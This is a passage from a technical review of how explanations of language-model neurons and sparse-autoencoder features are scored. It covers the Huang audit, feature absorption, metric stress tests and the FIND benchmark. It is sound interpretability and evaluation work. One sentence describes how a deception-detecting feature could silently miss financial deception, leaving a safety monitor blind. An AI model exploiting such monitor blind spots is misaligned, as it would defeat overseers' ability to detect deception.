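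Small samples also make the scores unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly redrew the activating examples for about 250 features in each of two models, then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features rather than from which examples were drawn. They count anything below 50% as poor. The estimate was about zero for simulation in both models, and 18% and 7% for detection. If an explanation gained two or three points by covering an exception, that gain would be hard to distinguish from the variation between draws.

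Some tests now include near misses, but mostly as an optional extra. Feldhus and Kopf mention studies that include "distractor" texts, and they call for stress tests on adversarial or unfamiliar texts. In November 2026, *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated explanations fail, still relied on scores that compare activating texts with randomly chosen non-activating ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), from the same month, tests each feature's explanations on up to 50 activating texts and 50 random inactive ones, and then on up to 50 "harder negatives", which are texts where a similar feature fires and the target feature doesn't. It reports the random and hard results separately, so readers can see when explanations do well on the easy texts but fail on the near misses.

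## Where do high-scoring explanations of neurons fail?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues took the explanations that OpenAI's procedure had scored highest and tested them both for false alarms and for omissions.

### An audit of 300 explanations

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations scored at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%. They drew 300 of these neurons at random and prepared two sets of test sentences for each.

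One set tests for false alarms. GPT-3.5 lists 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and puts each in a sentence. For "color-related words", these include "violet" and "magenta". If the explanation is right, the neuron should fire on everything in the list.

The other set tests for omissions. Huang and colleagues searched a large collection of text for words on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each word fits the explanation. They then checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

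Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the neurons did not fire on 36% of the words their explanations covered, and the explanations missed half of the words on which the neurons fired. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. The explanations did contain real information, because pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero. But precision times recall was 0.32 in the audit, while a correlation of 0.8 implies about 0.64 by the approximation given earlier.

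Among the 300 explanations, those with higher original scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). This may be partly because all 300 had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the two quantities hardly varies. So the original score doesn't help choose among the top explanations, but it might still separate a good explanation from a terrible one. The audit couldn't test that because it included no low-scoring explanations.

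Some of the errors have a clear pattern. A neuron with the explanation "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". Another, with the explanation "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after the word "on", and it failed to fire only on weekdays without "on" before them. Both kinds of error occurred because the explanation left out this context.

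A third neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the adjective, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point". The neuron responded about as strongly to the big changes as to the small ones. They also read 100 explanations with omissions and found at least six in which the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the explanation described, as with "below" and "above".

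When an explanation left out some of what a neuron fired on, the missing inputs were usually unrelated to the explanation but related to each other. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had higher precision than the rest (0.78 against 0.62).

These figures depend on how one reads the explanations, many of which are vague. It isn't clear whether "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" predicts firing on 1995, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the words "related to". Counting an explanation's errors requires first deciding what it predicts, and a looser reading usually produces fewer omissions and more false alarms.

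Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their explanations suggest. For example, they gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The capital of Canada is", but set some of its neurons to the values they take when the prompt names a different place. If those neurons encode the location, the model should answer with the other place's capital. On most tasks, picking neurons by their explanations worked about as well as picking them at random. Explanations about numbers did somewhat better. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

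### Half false, with a perfect score

Huang and colleagues give a small example of how an explanation can score well and still often be wrong. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test uses five excerpts that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. The five strong excerpts all contain "2000", so they support the correct part of the explanation but rarely test the claim about "2001". The test will normally reveal the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts.

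If a share *q* of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 5*q*

where the approximation holds when *q* is small. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", this chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the explanation predicts exactly what the neuron does and gets a perfect score, although half of what it claims is false.

The failure of the "stop" neuron's explanation in the previous section went undetected in the same way, but to find it a tester would have had to think of the missing context. Here the year that exposes the failure, "2001", is in the explanation itself, so a tester who tries everything the explanation covers will test it and find a precision of 0.50. The audit therefore starts from lists of words that fit the explanation instead of waiting for them to come up in random text.

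A test that starts from a list of words counts each word equally, however often people use it. If "2000" were nine times as common as "2001", this explanation would fail one time in two on the list but only one time in ten in ordinary text. The audit's 0.64 is an average over the words that GPT-3.5 generated, and the figure for ordinary text could be higher or lower.

### Was the audit too strict?

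OpenAI claimed only that these explanations covered a neuron's strongest activations, but the audit by Huang and colleagues tested them against all of the neuron's activations and counted any value above zero as firing. Under that rule, missing a word that barely activates the neuron counts as much as missing one that activates it strongly, and some of those faint activations may be noise.

This is a good objection to the recall of 0.50, but not to the precision of 0.64. Counting any activation above zero as firing makes high precision easier to get, because even the faintest response to a covered word is a hit. A stricter threshold would turn some hits into false alarms, but never the reverse, and the number of covered words would stay the same. So 0.64 is the highest precision the explanations could have had on these sentences at any threshold of zero or above.

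The weekday neuron's strongest activations may still be mostly on weekdays. That could be true even if most mentions of a weekday had no effect on the neuron, so it is a different claim from "the neuron fires on weekdays". But the published explanation is just "days of the week", which few people would read as describing only the strongest activations.

### Feature absorption

The errors so far came from how someone described the neuron. With sparse autoencoders, training the features can also create exceptions, in a predictable way. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) while looking for features that track the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google.

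In one autoencoder, feature 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short". Feature 1085 fired on "short", "SHORT" and other variants.

The cause is the autoencoder's training objective, which rewards reproducing a layer's activations accurately with few features active at a time. The activations for "short" contain one component for the word itself and another for its first letter. The autoencoder could reproduce them by switching on both the "short" feature and the "starts with S" feature. But "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can build the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leave the general feature off. This uses one fewer feature and is just as accurate. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

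A common version of the penalty is the sum of all the feature activations. Suppose the two components are at right angles and each has length 1. Using two features then gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions needs an activation of √2 to produce the same vector, so the penalty is only about 1.41. The penalty can be reduced in the same way whenever one concept includes another. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of pigs and mammals, where the penalty is lower if the autoencoder learns one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pig".

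Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in artificial data whose underlying concepts they knew. When four concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. They then changed the second concept so that it appeared only when the first did, and the feature for the first concept stopped activating whenever the second was present. Since the first concept occurred in 25% of the inputs and the second in 5%, the feature missed a fifth of the first concept's occurrences. The researchers also proved that absorption improves the autoencoder's training score in this situation.

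Experiments on Gemma confirmed that feature 1085 had taken over from feature 6510 the job of signalling that "short" starts with S. Feature 1085 points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 does, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S-words, so it contributes about the same amount. Switching off feature 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After the "starts with S" component was removed from feature 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

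To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues go through these steps for each letter:

1. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the first letter of a word from the model's activations.
2. They find the feature that best tracks the letter, or the group of features if the autoencoder has divided the letter up. One autoencoder had separate features for "l" and "L", for example, which is harmless because both are easy to find.
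3. They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those features are silent.
4. For each such word, they estimate how much switching off each of the other features would hurt the model's ability to name the letter.
5. They count the word as absorbed if one feature has a much larger effect than any other and points at least slightly in the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It is probably too low, because it misses cases where absorption is spread across several narrow features or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a different token. Karvonen and colleagues later extended the measure to cover partial and shared absorption and to work at every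 layer.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Autoencoders with more features, or with fewer features active at a time, had more absorption, and changing those settings did not eliminate it. Newer designs reduce it. Of the seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared, the Matryoshka autoencoder did best on absorption. It reproduces the activations several times, first with a small group of its features and then with larger and larger groups, which favors keeping general concepts whole.

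In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial data set with 16,384 known concepts, of which 10,880 belong to hierarchies like "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal". They know when each concept is present, so they can check every feature against the truth. Matryoshka autoencoders again matched the concepts best, but no design recovered them perfectly, even though the data met the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders.

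Absorption makes a simple description slightly wrong in a way that scores barely register. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate it with a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the tokens that begin with S and fails on an arbitrary 5%. The description "tokens that start with S" then has a recall of 100% and a precision of 95%, which gives a correlation of about 0.975. If one token in ten starts with S, the agreement rate is 99.5%. (Chanin and colleagues report these gaps as low recall, because they are grading the feature as a detector of S-words. For someone grading the description, the same gaps are false alarms, and they lower precision.)

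These exceptions would also be hard to describe. The gaps in a list of S-words look random, but each is caused by another feature. A describer who sees only the texts that activate feature 6510 has no reason to look at feature 1085. A complete description would need an exception for every word or concept that some narrower feature has absorbed.

Chanin and colleagues worry most about people who want to use features to detect things like bias or deception. Suppose a feature seems to track deceptive statements, but a narrower feature has absorbed the ones about money. A monitor relying on the general feature would work well on most test cases but miss financial deception.

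### Other roles at lower activations

An explanation may also fit a neuron's strongest activations but fail for weaker ones. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, studied this in ResNet-50, an older network that classifies photographs. They switched off its neurons one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss (the training measure of its error) changed on each of 50,000 images. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most strongly.

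| Images, starting with the most strongly activating | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly have, per image, between seven and eight times the average effect. But they are so few that they account for almost none of the total effect, and some popular methods for describing neurons looked only at the top 15 or the top 100.

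A neuron's weaker activations can correspond to a concept unrelated to its strongest ones. Neuron 136 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A description based only on the images that activated it most would leave out the animals. Neuron 140 responded to birds across its whole range, though to different kinds of bird at different strengths. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. One of their descriptions begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled".

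The table may exaggerate how much the weaker activations matter. Oikarinen and Weng calculated the total effect by adding up the sizes of the changes, regardless of whether each one helped or hurt. Small, meaningless changes on tens of thousands of images therefore add to the share of the weaker activations instead of cancelling out. The dog-like animals are better evidence because they form a recognisable group that a description could have included.

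### One main job per neuron

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a much more favourable picture of neurons, at least in current language models. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one side of a neuron's range, either its positive or its negative activations, so one neuron can have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

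If that is right, many of the seemingly unrelated extras that earlier audits found may be related. Cammarata thinks that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron had two separate jobs. Tools can create the same impression. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have some unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

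A neuron with one main job can still have exceptions. "The letters iy" would be a fair summary of that neuron's main job but would be wrong about "do it yourself". Cammarata's 90% figure explicitly allows for small related offshoots, and it also depends on how far down the neuron's activation range one looks. A Donald Trump neuron also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and the *Titanic* neuron does so for steam engines and other voyages. Cammarata finds that including weak activations mostly adds related things. This suggests that the neurons make sense, but the description "Trump" alone would still fail to predict the activations for MAGA hats.

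One reason to accept such omissions is that weak activations may have little effect on the model's output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence in the top 3% and the bottom 3% of their range, and that descriptions can predict stronger activations more precisely.

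The 2.9% is an average over tokens, so it can hide exceptions just as an average fidelity score can. If the whole rise fell on 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would go up by nearly three times the model's average loss. The experiment also ranks neurons against each other on each token, so a neuron whose activation is low in its own range is kept if most of its neighbours are even less active. The result therefore doesn't mean that a describer can ignore everything below the top few percent of each neuron's range.

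The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons are counted. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. The same post reports tests on 23 open models, all held to the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models could manage with a smaller share of their neurons, but the number per token went up. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of activations to describe for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post does not test Cammarata's 90% figure, but a study of it is planned.

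Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A language model given one of these descriptions could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This result isn't comparable to the much lower precision and recall in the 2023 audit. The model had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, which rarely includes near misses, whereas Huang and colleagues searched for them.

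Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the model's output when it is active (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic, November 2026). In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

The 1% includes only neurons that add unrelated concepts at once. It would not include a neuron that adds one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others, as a language-model version of the snow-and-dogs neuron might. The finding therefore doesn't show how many different inputs a description has to cover.

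Shone and Dunlap also show that a neuron can have a simple effect and still be poorly described. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the model is retrieving either the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the name of the fourth Gospel's author. The neuron has the same effect in both cases, although the texts that activate it are unrelated. The automated description of when it activates, from the Transluce project discussed earlier, doesn't mention John.

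How much the remaining activations matter depends on why someone wants the description. If the aim is to understand what a model usually does, the strong activations may be enough. But testingthewaters (2026), replying to the Goodfire work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that one early reason for this kind of research was that it might reveal harmful behaviour nobody had noticed or expected. Such behaviour may appear only on unusual inputs. Tigges and colleagues themselves report a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. On a typical sample of text, the description "Colorado" would predict that neuron's activations very well, and the score would reflect the missing mode only if the sample included passages about tornadoes.

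## Which metrics notice missing or extra cases?

Adding passages about tornadoes to the test helps only if the score then falls for a description that gets them wrong. How far it falls, if at all, depends on the *metric*, the formula that turns the predictions and the real activations into a score. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies that evaluate explanations of neurons and features, and found that each used only one or two metrics, usually without giving a reason. They then tested 18 metrics to see whether each one lowers the score when a description leaves cases out and when it covers too many.

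### Three parts of every evaluation

Some of these studies pay people to judge whether a description fits the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Others have a language model simulate the activations, or compare the neuron with a labelled data set. Oikarinen and colleagues write nearly all of them in one notation, called NeuronEval, which has three parts:

- a vector of activations, with the neuron's activation on each test input
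- a vector of concept labels, with a number from 0 to 1 for each input that records whether the description applies to it
- a metric that compares the two vectors

In OpenAI's procedure, the labels are GPT-4's predicted activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the metric is correlation. In a typical study with paid raters, the raters see only the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, and the score is the share of those inputs that fit the description, which is recall in this notation. The raters never see an input on which the neuron is inactive, so they can't find false alarms.

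### The pets neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. The table gives the recall, precision and *intersection over union* (IoU) of four descriptions of this neuron. IoU is the number of inputs on which the neuron fires and the description applies, divided by the number on which the neuron fires, the description applies, or both.

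| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it applies to all three images that activate the neuron. Recall ignores the bear, monkey and flamingo, which the label also covers. "Dog" misses the cat but still has perfect precision, since every image it applies to activates the neuron. Both errors reduce IoU. The missed cat lowers the numerator for "dog", and the three false alarms raise the denominator for "animal", so only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

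### Deleting and adding labels

The two tests apply the same idea to any metric. Each takes the labels for a neuron's best available description and changes some at random. The *Missing Labels Test* deletes each positive label with probability one half, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The *Extra Labels Test* gives positive labels to randomly chosen other inputs until the number of positive labels has about doubled, to imitate a description that is too broad.

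The damaged labels should score lower than the originals. Oikarinen and colleagues put every metric on a scale from 0 to 1 and count a success for each neuron whose score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if it succeeds on more than 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests on real units from eight set-ups, covering image classifiers and two GPT-2 models, and on simulated neurons that fire exactly when a concept is present. The simulated neurons' concepts range from those present in half of all inputs to those present in one in 10,000. A metric has to pass on both the real and the simulated neurons.

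The table lists the metrics that passed and the most familiar ones that failed, with the share of real neurons for which each metric's score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
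| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the means. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is for graded labels and summarises precision and recall across every possible cut-off between "applies" and "doesn't apply". AUC is the chance that a random input on which the neuron fires has a higher label than a random input on which it is silent. Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation where the description applies minus its average where it doesn't.

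The 90% rule is an average over the eight set-ups, and it hides an exception. For the final layer of a network that recognises places, deleting half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of the neurons. F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the number of firing inputs plus the number of labelled inputs. If the labelled inputs greatly outnumber the firing ones, deleting half the labels roughly halves both the top and the bottom of that fraction, so F1 barely changes. This may have happened here, since Oikarinen and colleagues chose a separate threshold for "firing" for each metric. Correlation needs no such threshold and succeeded on at least 97% of neurons in every set-up.

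### Why rare neurons defeat most metrics

Recall can't fall when a description covers more inputs, so it fails the Extra Labels Test on every neuron. Precision fails the Missing Labels Test because randomly deleting labels removes hits and false alarms in the same proportion. Precision therefore changes only by chance, and for real neurons it fell a little less than half the time.

Most of the other failures occur because the neuron is rarely active. If a neuron fires on a share *f* of inputs and a description matches it perfectly, deleting half the description's positive labels lowers accuracy by *f*/2, and doubling them lowers it by *f*. For a neuron that fires on one input in 1,000, accuracy falls by 0.0005 and 0.001, which is too small to count.

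Balanced accuracy gives the firing inputs as a group the same weight as the silent ones, so deleting half the labels lowers it by 0.25, however rarely the neuron fires. Doubling the labels lowers it by only about 0.0005, because the extra labels fall among the silent inputs, which outnumber the firing ones 999 to 1. AUC is insensitive to extra labels for the same reason. Mean activation difference is instead insensitive to missing labels. If half of them are deleted, the neuron still fires on every input that remains labelled, and the missed firings barely change the average over a huge number of silent inputs.

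Correlation passes when the test inputs are a random sample and fails with top-and-random sampling. For the latter, Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the most strongly activating 0.2%, plus 25 random ones. As with the "stop" neuron, the score can fall only if one of the random inputs has an extra label. For a concept found in 1% of inputs, the chance is about 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. In the simulations, the score fell 22.6% of the time for such a concept and 2.7% of the time for a concept found in one input in 1,000. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues found such low F1 scores among explanations that OpenAI's test had rated highly.

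Several of the metrics that fail on rare neurons do well on more common ones. On a data set of birds whose concepts each appear in at least 5% of the images, balanced accuracy passed both tests on every neuron. So failure depends on the choice of inputs as well as the metric. EleutherAI's detection test, for example, penalizes broad descriptions only lightly because it combines balanced accuracy with random counterexamples. If the counterexamples were near misses, and an overly broad description applied to half of them, the description's balanced accuracy would fall by 0.25.

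Testers who generate their own inputs have a reason to prefer a metric that fails the test for missing labels. Suppose a tester asks an image generator for pictures of pets and treats every picture in an ordinary data set as "not a pet". Some of those pictures do show pets, so their labels are missing, and a metric that penalises missing labels will give a correct description a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest doing as Huang and colleagues did, using generated inputs for precision and existing ones for recall, then combining the two into F1. They also found that the harmonic mean of two flawed metrics often passes both tests if each metric passes the test the other fails.

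### Units whose meaning is known

Giving damaged labels a lower score is a modest requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether the metrics score correct descriptions above wrong ones. They used units whose meaning is known in advance, such as an image classifier's output neuron for each category. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked higher, from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

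Correlation had the highest average score over ten set-ups, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (0.81 each). Recall scored 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling scored 0.66. The ranking broadly agrees with the two tests, but precision, which fails one of them, scored 0.80, almost as high as F1. Most of the wrong descriptions in this comparison name a different category, and precision is good enough to reject those. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well a metric separates a correct description from a nearly correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues add that output neurons may differ systematically from the hidden neurons that people usually want to describe.

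They also found a flaw in cosine similarity and recommend correlation instead. Adding 1 to all of a neuron's activations doesn't change which inputs activate it most, but in one set-up it lowered the metric's result from 0.90 to 0.04. This did not affect the other metrics.

### Half the cases, or one in twenty

A metric passes the test if its score falls when a description loses half its cases or covers twice as many as it should. Oikarinen and colleagues say the size of the fall doesn't matter for the test, and they call passing necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric. The size matters a great deal for detecting exceptions, because they usually make up far less than half of a neuron's behaviour.

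The next table shows how far each passing metric falls when an otherwise perfect description of a rarely active neuron misses some firings. The correlation figures use the earlier approximation, the square root of precision times recall.

| Metric | Misses 50% | Misses 5% | Misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, cosine similarity | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| IoU, AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

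(Oikarinen and colleagues report a fall of about 0.146 for correlation in the Missing Labels Test. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, so putting it on a scale from 0 to 1 halves every difference.)

A description that leaves out a 5% slice still has a correlation of 0.975, which most readers would take as a sign that nothing important is missing. A description that is slightly too broad also scores high. In the example from Karvonen and colleagues, the description "tokens that start with S" gets an F1 of 0.974 and an IoU of 0.95 for the "starts with S" feature.

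The limit of 0.001 is so low that correlation could pass a test with much smaller errors. For a simulated neuron that matches its description perfectly, deleting one label in 200 would lower the rescaled correlation by about 0.00125, enough to pass. The tests distinguish metrics that change when there is an error from metrics that barely change, but they don't show whether anyone would notice the change.

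IoU and F1 always rank descriptions in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Near the top of the scale, a small omission lowers IoU twice as much as F1, but this doesn't make IoU better at finding exceptions.

A real exception also differs from the randomly deleted labels because it follows a pattern someone can state, such as "except in South America". With yes/no labels and yes/no firing, this doesn't affect the score. The metrics use only the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct non-firings, so missing 5% lowers the score equally whether the misses share a topic or are scattered at random. With graded activations, the pattern can matter. Random deletion removes both strong and weak firings, but a real exception may contain only weak ones, in which case correlation falls even less than the table suggests.

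Oikarinen and colleagues also tried deleting only a quarter of the labels. In another variation, they replaced random deletion with real subcategories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and kept only the labels of a category's largest subcategory. The same metrics did well as before. They conclude that random subsets are a good model of real ones, which is fair for descriptions that are much too narrow. But keeping only the largest subcategory leaves out everything else in the category. Imitating a missed exception would require deleting only the smallest subcategory and keeping the rest. They never deliberately deleted less than a quarter of the labels in these variations.

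The passing metrics are still useful for comparing two descriptions. If the descriptions differ only in whether they include the exception, and both are tested on the same inputs, some of which trigger it, the complete one will have the higher correlation. In practice, descriptions differ in many ways, and chance variation in the test inputs can hide a difference of 0.025.

### Work since the tests

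Several later studies use metrics that pass both tests. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses correlation for that reason, and describes its evaluation as the first crowd-sourced one with a proper metric. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) has a language model write rules of at most 20 words for sets of tokens and grades the rules by F1.

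Other papers still rely partly or wholly on one-sided measures. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) scores each description of an image neuron by the neuron's average activation on generated images that fit the description, how well its activation separates those images from random ones, and a correlation. If a neuron that responds to pets were described as "dog", the description would do very well on the first two scores, since the neuron fires on every dog and on few random images. Only the correlation would be likely to show that the description was incomplete. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) judges its descriptions of hidden neurons by a mean activation rate alone.

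*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) extended the comparison to sampling error, which is how far a score from a limited set of inputs may be from its true value. In its simulations, accuracy had the smallest error, both for an ordinary concept and for one found in a thousandth of the inputs. Accuracy is still one of the least informative metrics, because it fails both label tests. For the rare concept, AUC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU. Chen has since proposed a different check, which compares each score with what a rule that doesn't use the explanation could get.

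An earlier study disputes part of the reasoning behind the two tests, though none of these studies disputes the tests themselves. Oikarinen and colleagues say that AUPRC succeeds because it was designed for data in which positive cases are rare, and that AUC handles such data badly, which is a common view in machine learning. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that AUPRC is not generally better than AUC for comparing models on such data. They also show that it can favour improvements in subgroups where positive cases are more common. Their subject is classifiers, but if the same holds for graded descriptions, AUPRC would give little credit for correcting an error in a slice where the neuron seldom fires, and where an exception could easily go unnoticed.

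No metric can detect an exception that is absent from the test inputs. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data comes after "Hello", the description "Tom" produces the same labels as the correct one, and every metric scores the two equally. The same study checked its own descriptions against regular expressions, which are exact text patterns. About half had an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

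## Do description writers find exceptions that were planted?

Nobody has a complete list of the exceptions in a real neuron or language model, so if a description mentions none, a tester can't tell whether the describer missed any. Some researchers therefore build the target themselves and plant an exception in it. They then know what a complete description would contain and can count how often describers leave the exception out.

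### Functions with an altered region

For FIND, the 2023 benchmark behind the capitals program, Schwettmann and colleagues made 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of text and 275 on words, all of known design. About 15% of the numeric functions return values close to a constant over part of their range. The word functions include 25 that look up a fact, such as a country's capital or a gemstone's colour, and each of these also comes in two altered versions. For example, one altered function returns the capital of every country except those in Asia, and another returns the colour of every gemstone except red ones. An altered region can also be large, as in the function that returns "undefined" for every head of state who is a man.

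The correct output is less certain for the word functions than for the numeric ones, which are ordinary code. A language model, Vicuna-13B, carries out each word function by following an instruction, and it was right on only 91.2% of the fact look-ups. A describer therefore sees errors in about 9% of those outputs, not far from the 6.2% of countries that make up the exception in the capitals program.

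Most of the describers were language models working as *agents*. An agent runs the function on some inputs, looks at the results and picks more inputs until it is ready to write a description. In one run, the function scored words by how closely they related to road transport. GPT-4 tried six common words, saw that only "car" scored high, and went on to other vehicles. It concluded that the function responds to ground transportation. This description was wrong about "train", which GPT-4 had already tested and which had scored only 0.13.

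The table gives the success rates of agents that started without examples. For most of the prose descriptions, a judge model picks which of three input–output pairs fits the description, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Functions | Form of description | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code | 12% | 33% |
| String | Code | 13% | 23% |
| String | Prose | 66% | 82% |
| Word concepts | Prose | 39% | 56% |
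| Fact look-ups | Prose | 37% | 78% |

Starting examples helped a lot. When GPT-4 began with ten words, two of them related to the function, its score rose to 89% on the word concepts and 92% on the look-ups.

Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the descriptions capture a function's global behaviour but miss local details. On the altered look-ups, the agents almost always missed the altered region and wrote nearly the same description as for the unaltered version. The researchers think the agents probably tried too few inputs. GPT-4 averaged only about four rounds of queries per function.

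The instructions may have contributed to the agents' failures, because the agents had to write a simple description that explains "most of the function behavior", and a description of the majority pattern does that. But they also knew from the same prompt that the rule might fail on some inputs and that they should describe those inputs. The agents used 2023 models, so their failures are a poor guide to how current agents would do on the same functions. The scoring also has a weakness that a better model wouldn't fix.

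### Full marks without the exception

FIND's limit for numeric code, a normalised squared error of 0.1, is loose enough to hide an altered region, as an earlier example showed. The effect is even stronger for f(x) = |x| on the range from −128 to 128, with the values between 40 and 52 replaced by 64. (FIND uses the function's own mean as the replacement value, and the mean of |x| over this range is 64.) An agent that misses the altered region will write code that returns |x| everywhere. Its average squared error is

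(1/256) × ∫₄₀⁵² (x − 64)² dx = 15.75

The average squared value of the altered function is about 5,554, so the normalised error is 15.75 / 5,554, or about 0.003. The code passes with an error about 35 times smaller than the limit. Since the result is only pass or fail, an agent that found the region and gave its exact boundaries would score no higher.

For this function, code that ignored the altered region would still pass if the region were moved or lengthened. Ignoring a bounded region gives an error of at most about 0.047, which happens when the region covers 20 units around zero, where |x| is furthest from 64. FIND also alters some functions everywhere above or below a chosen point, and code that ignores a change that large can fail. If |x| became 64 for all positive inputs, the error would be about 0.14.

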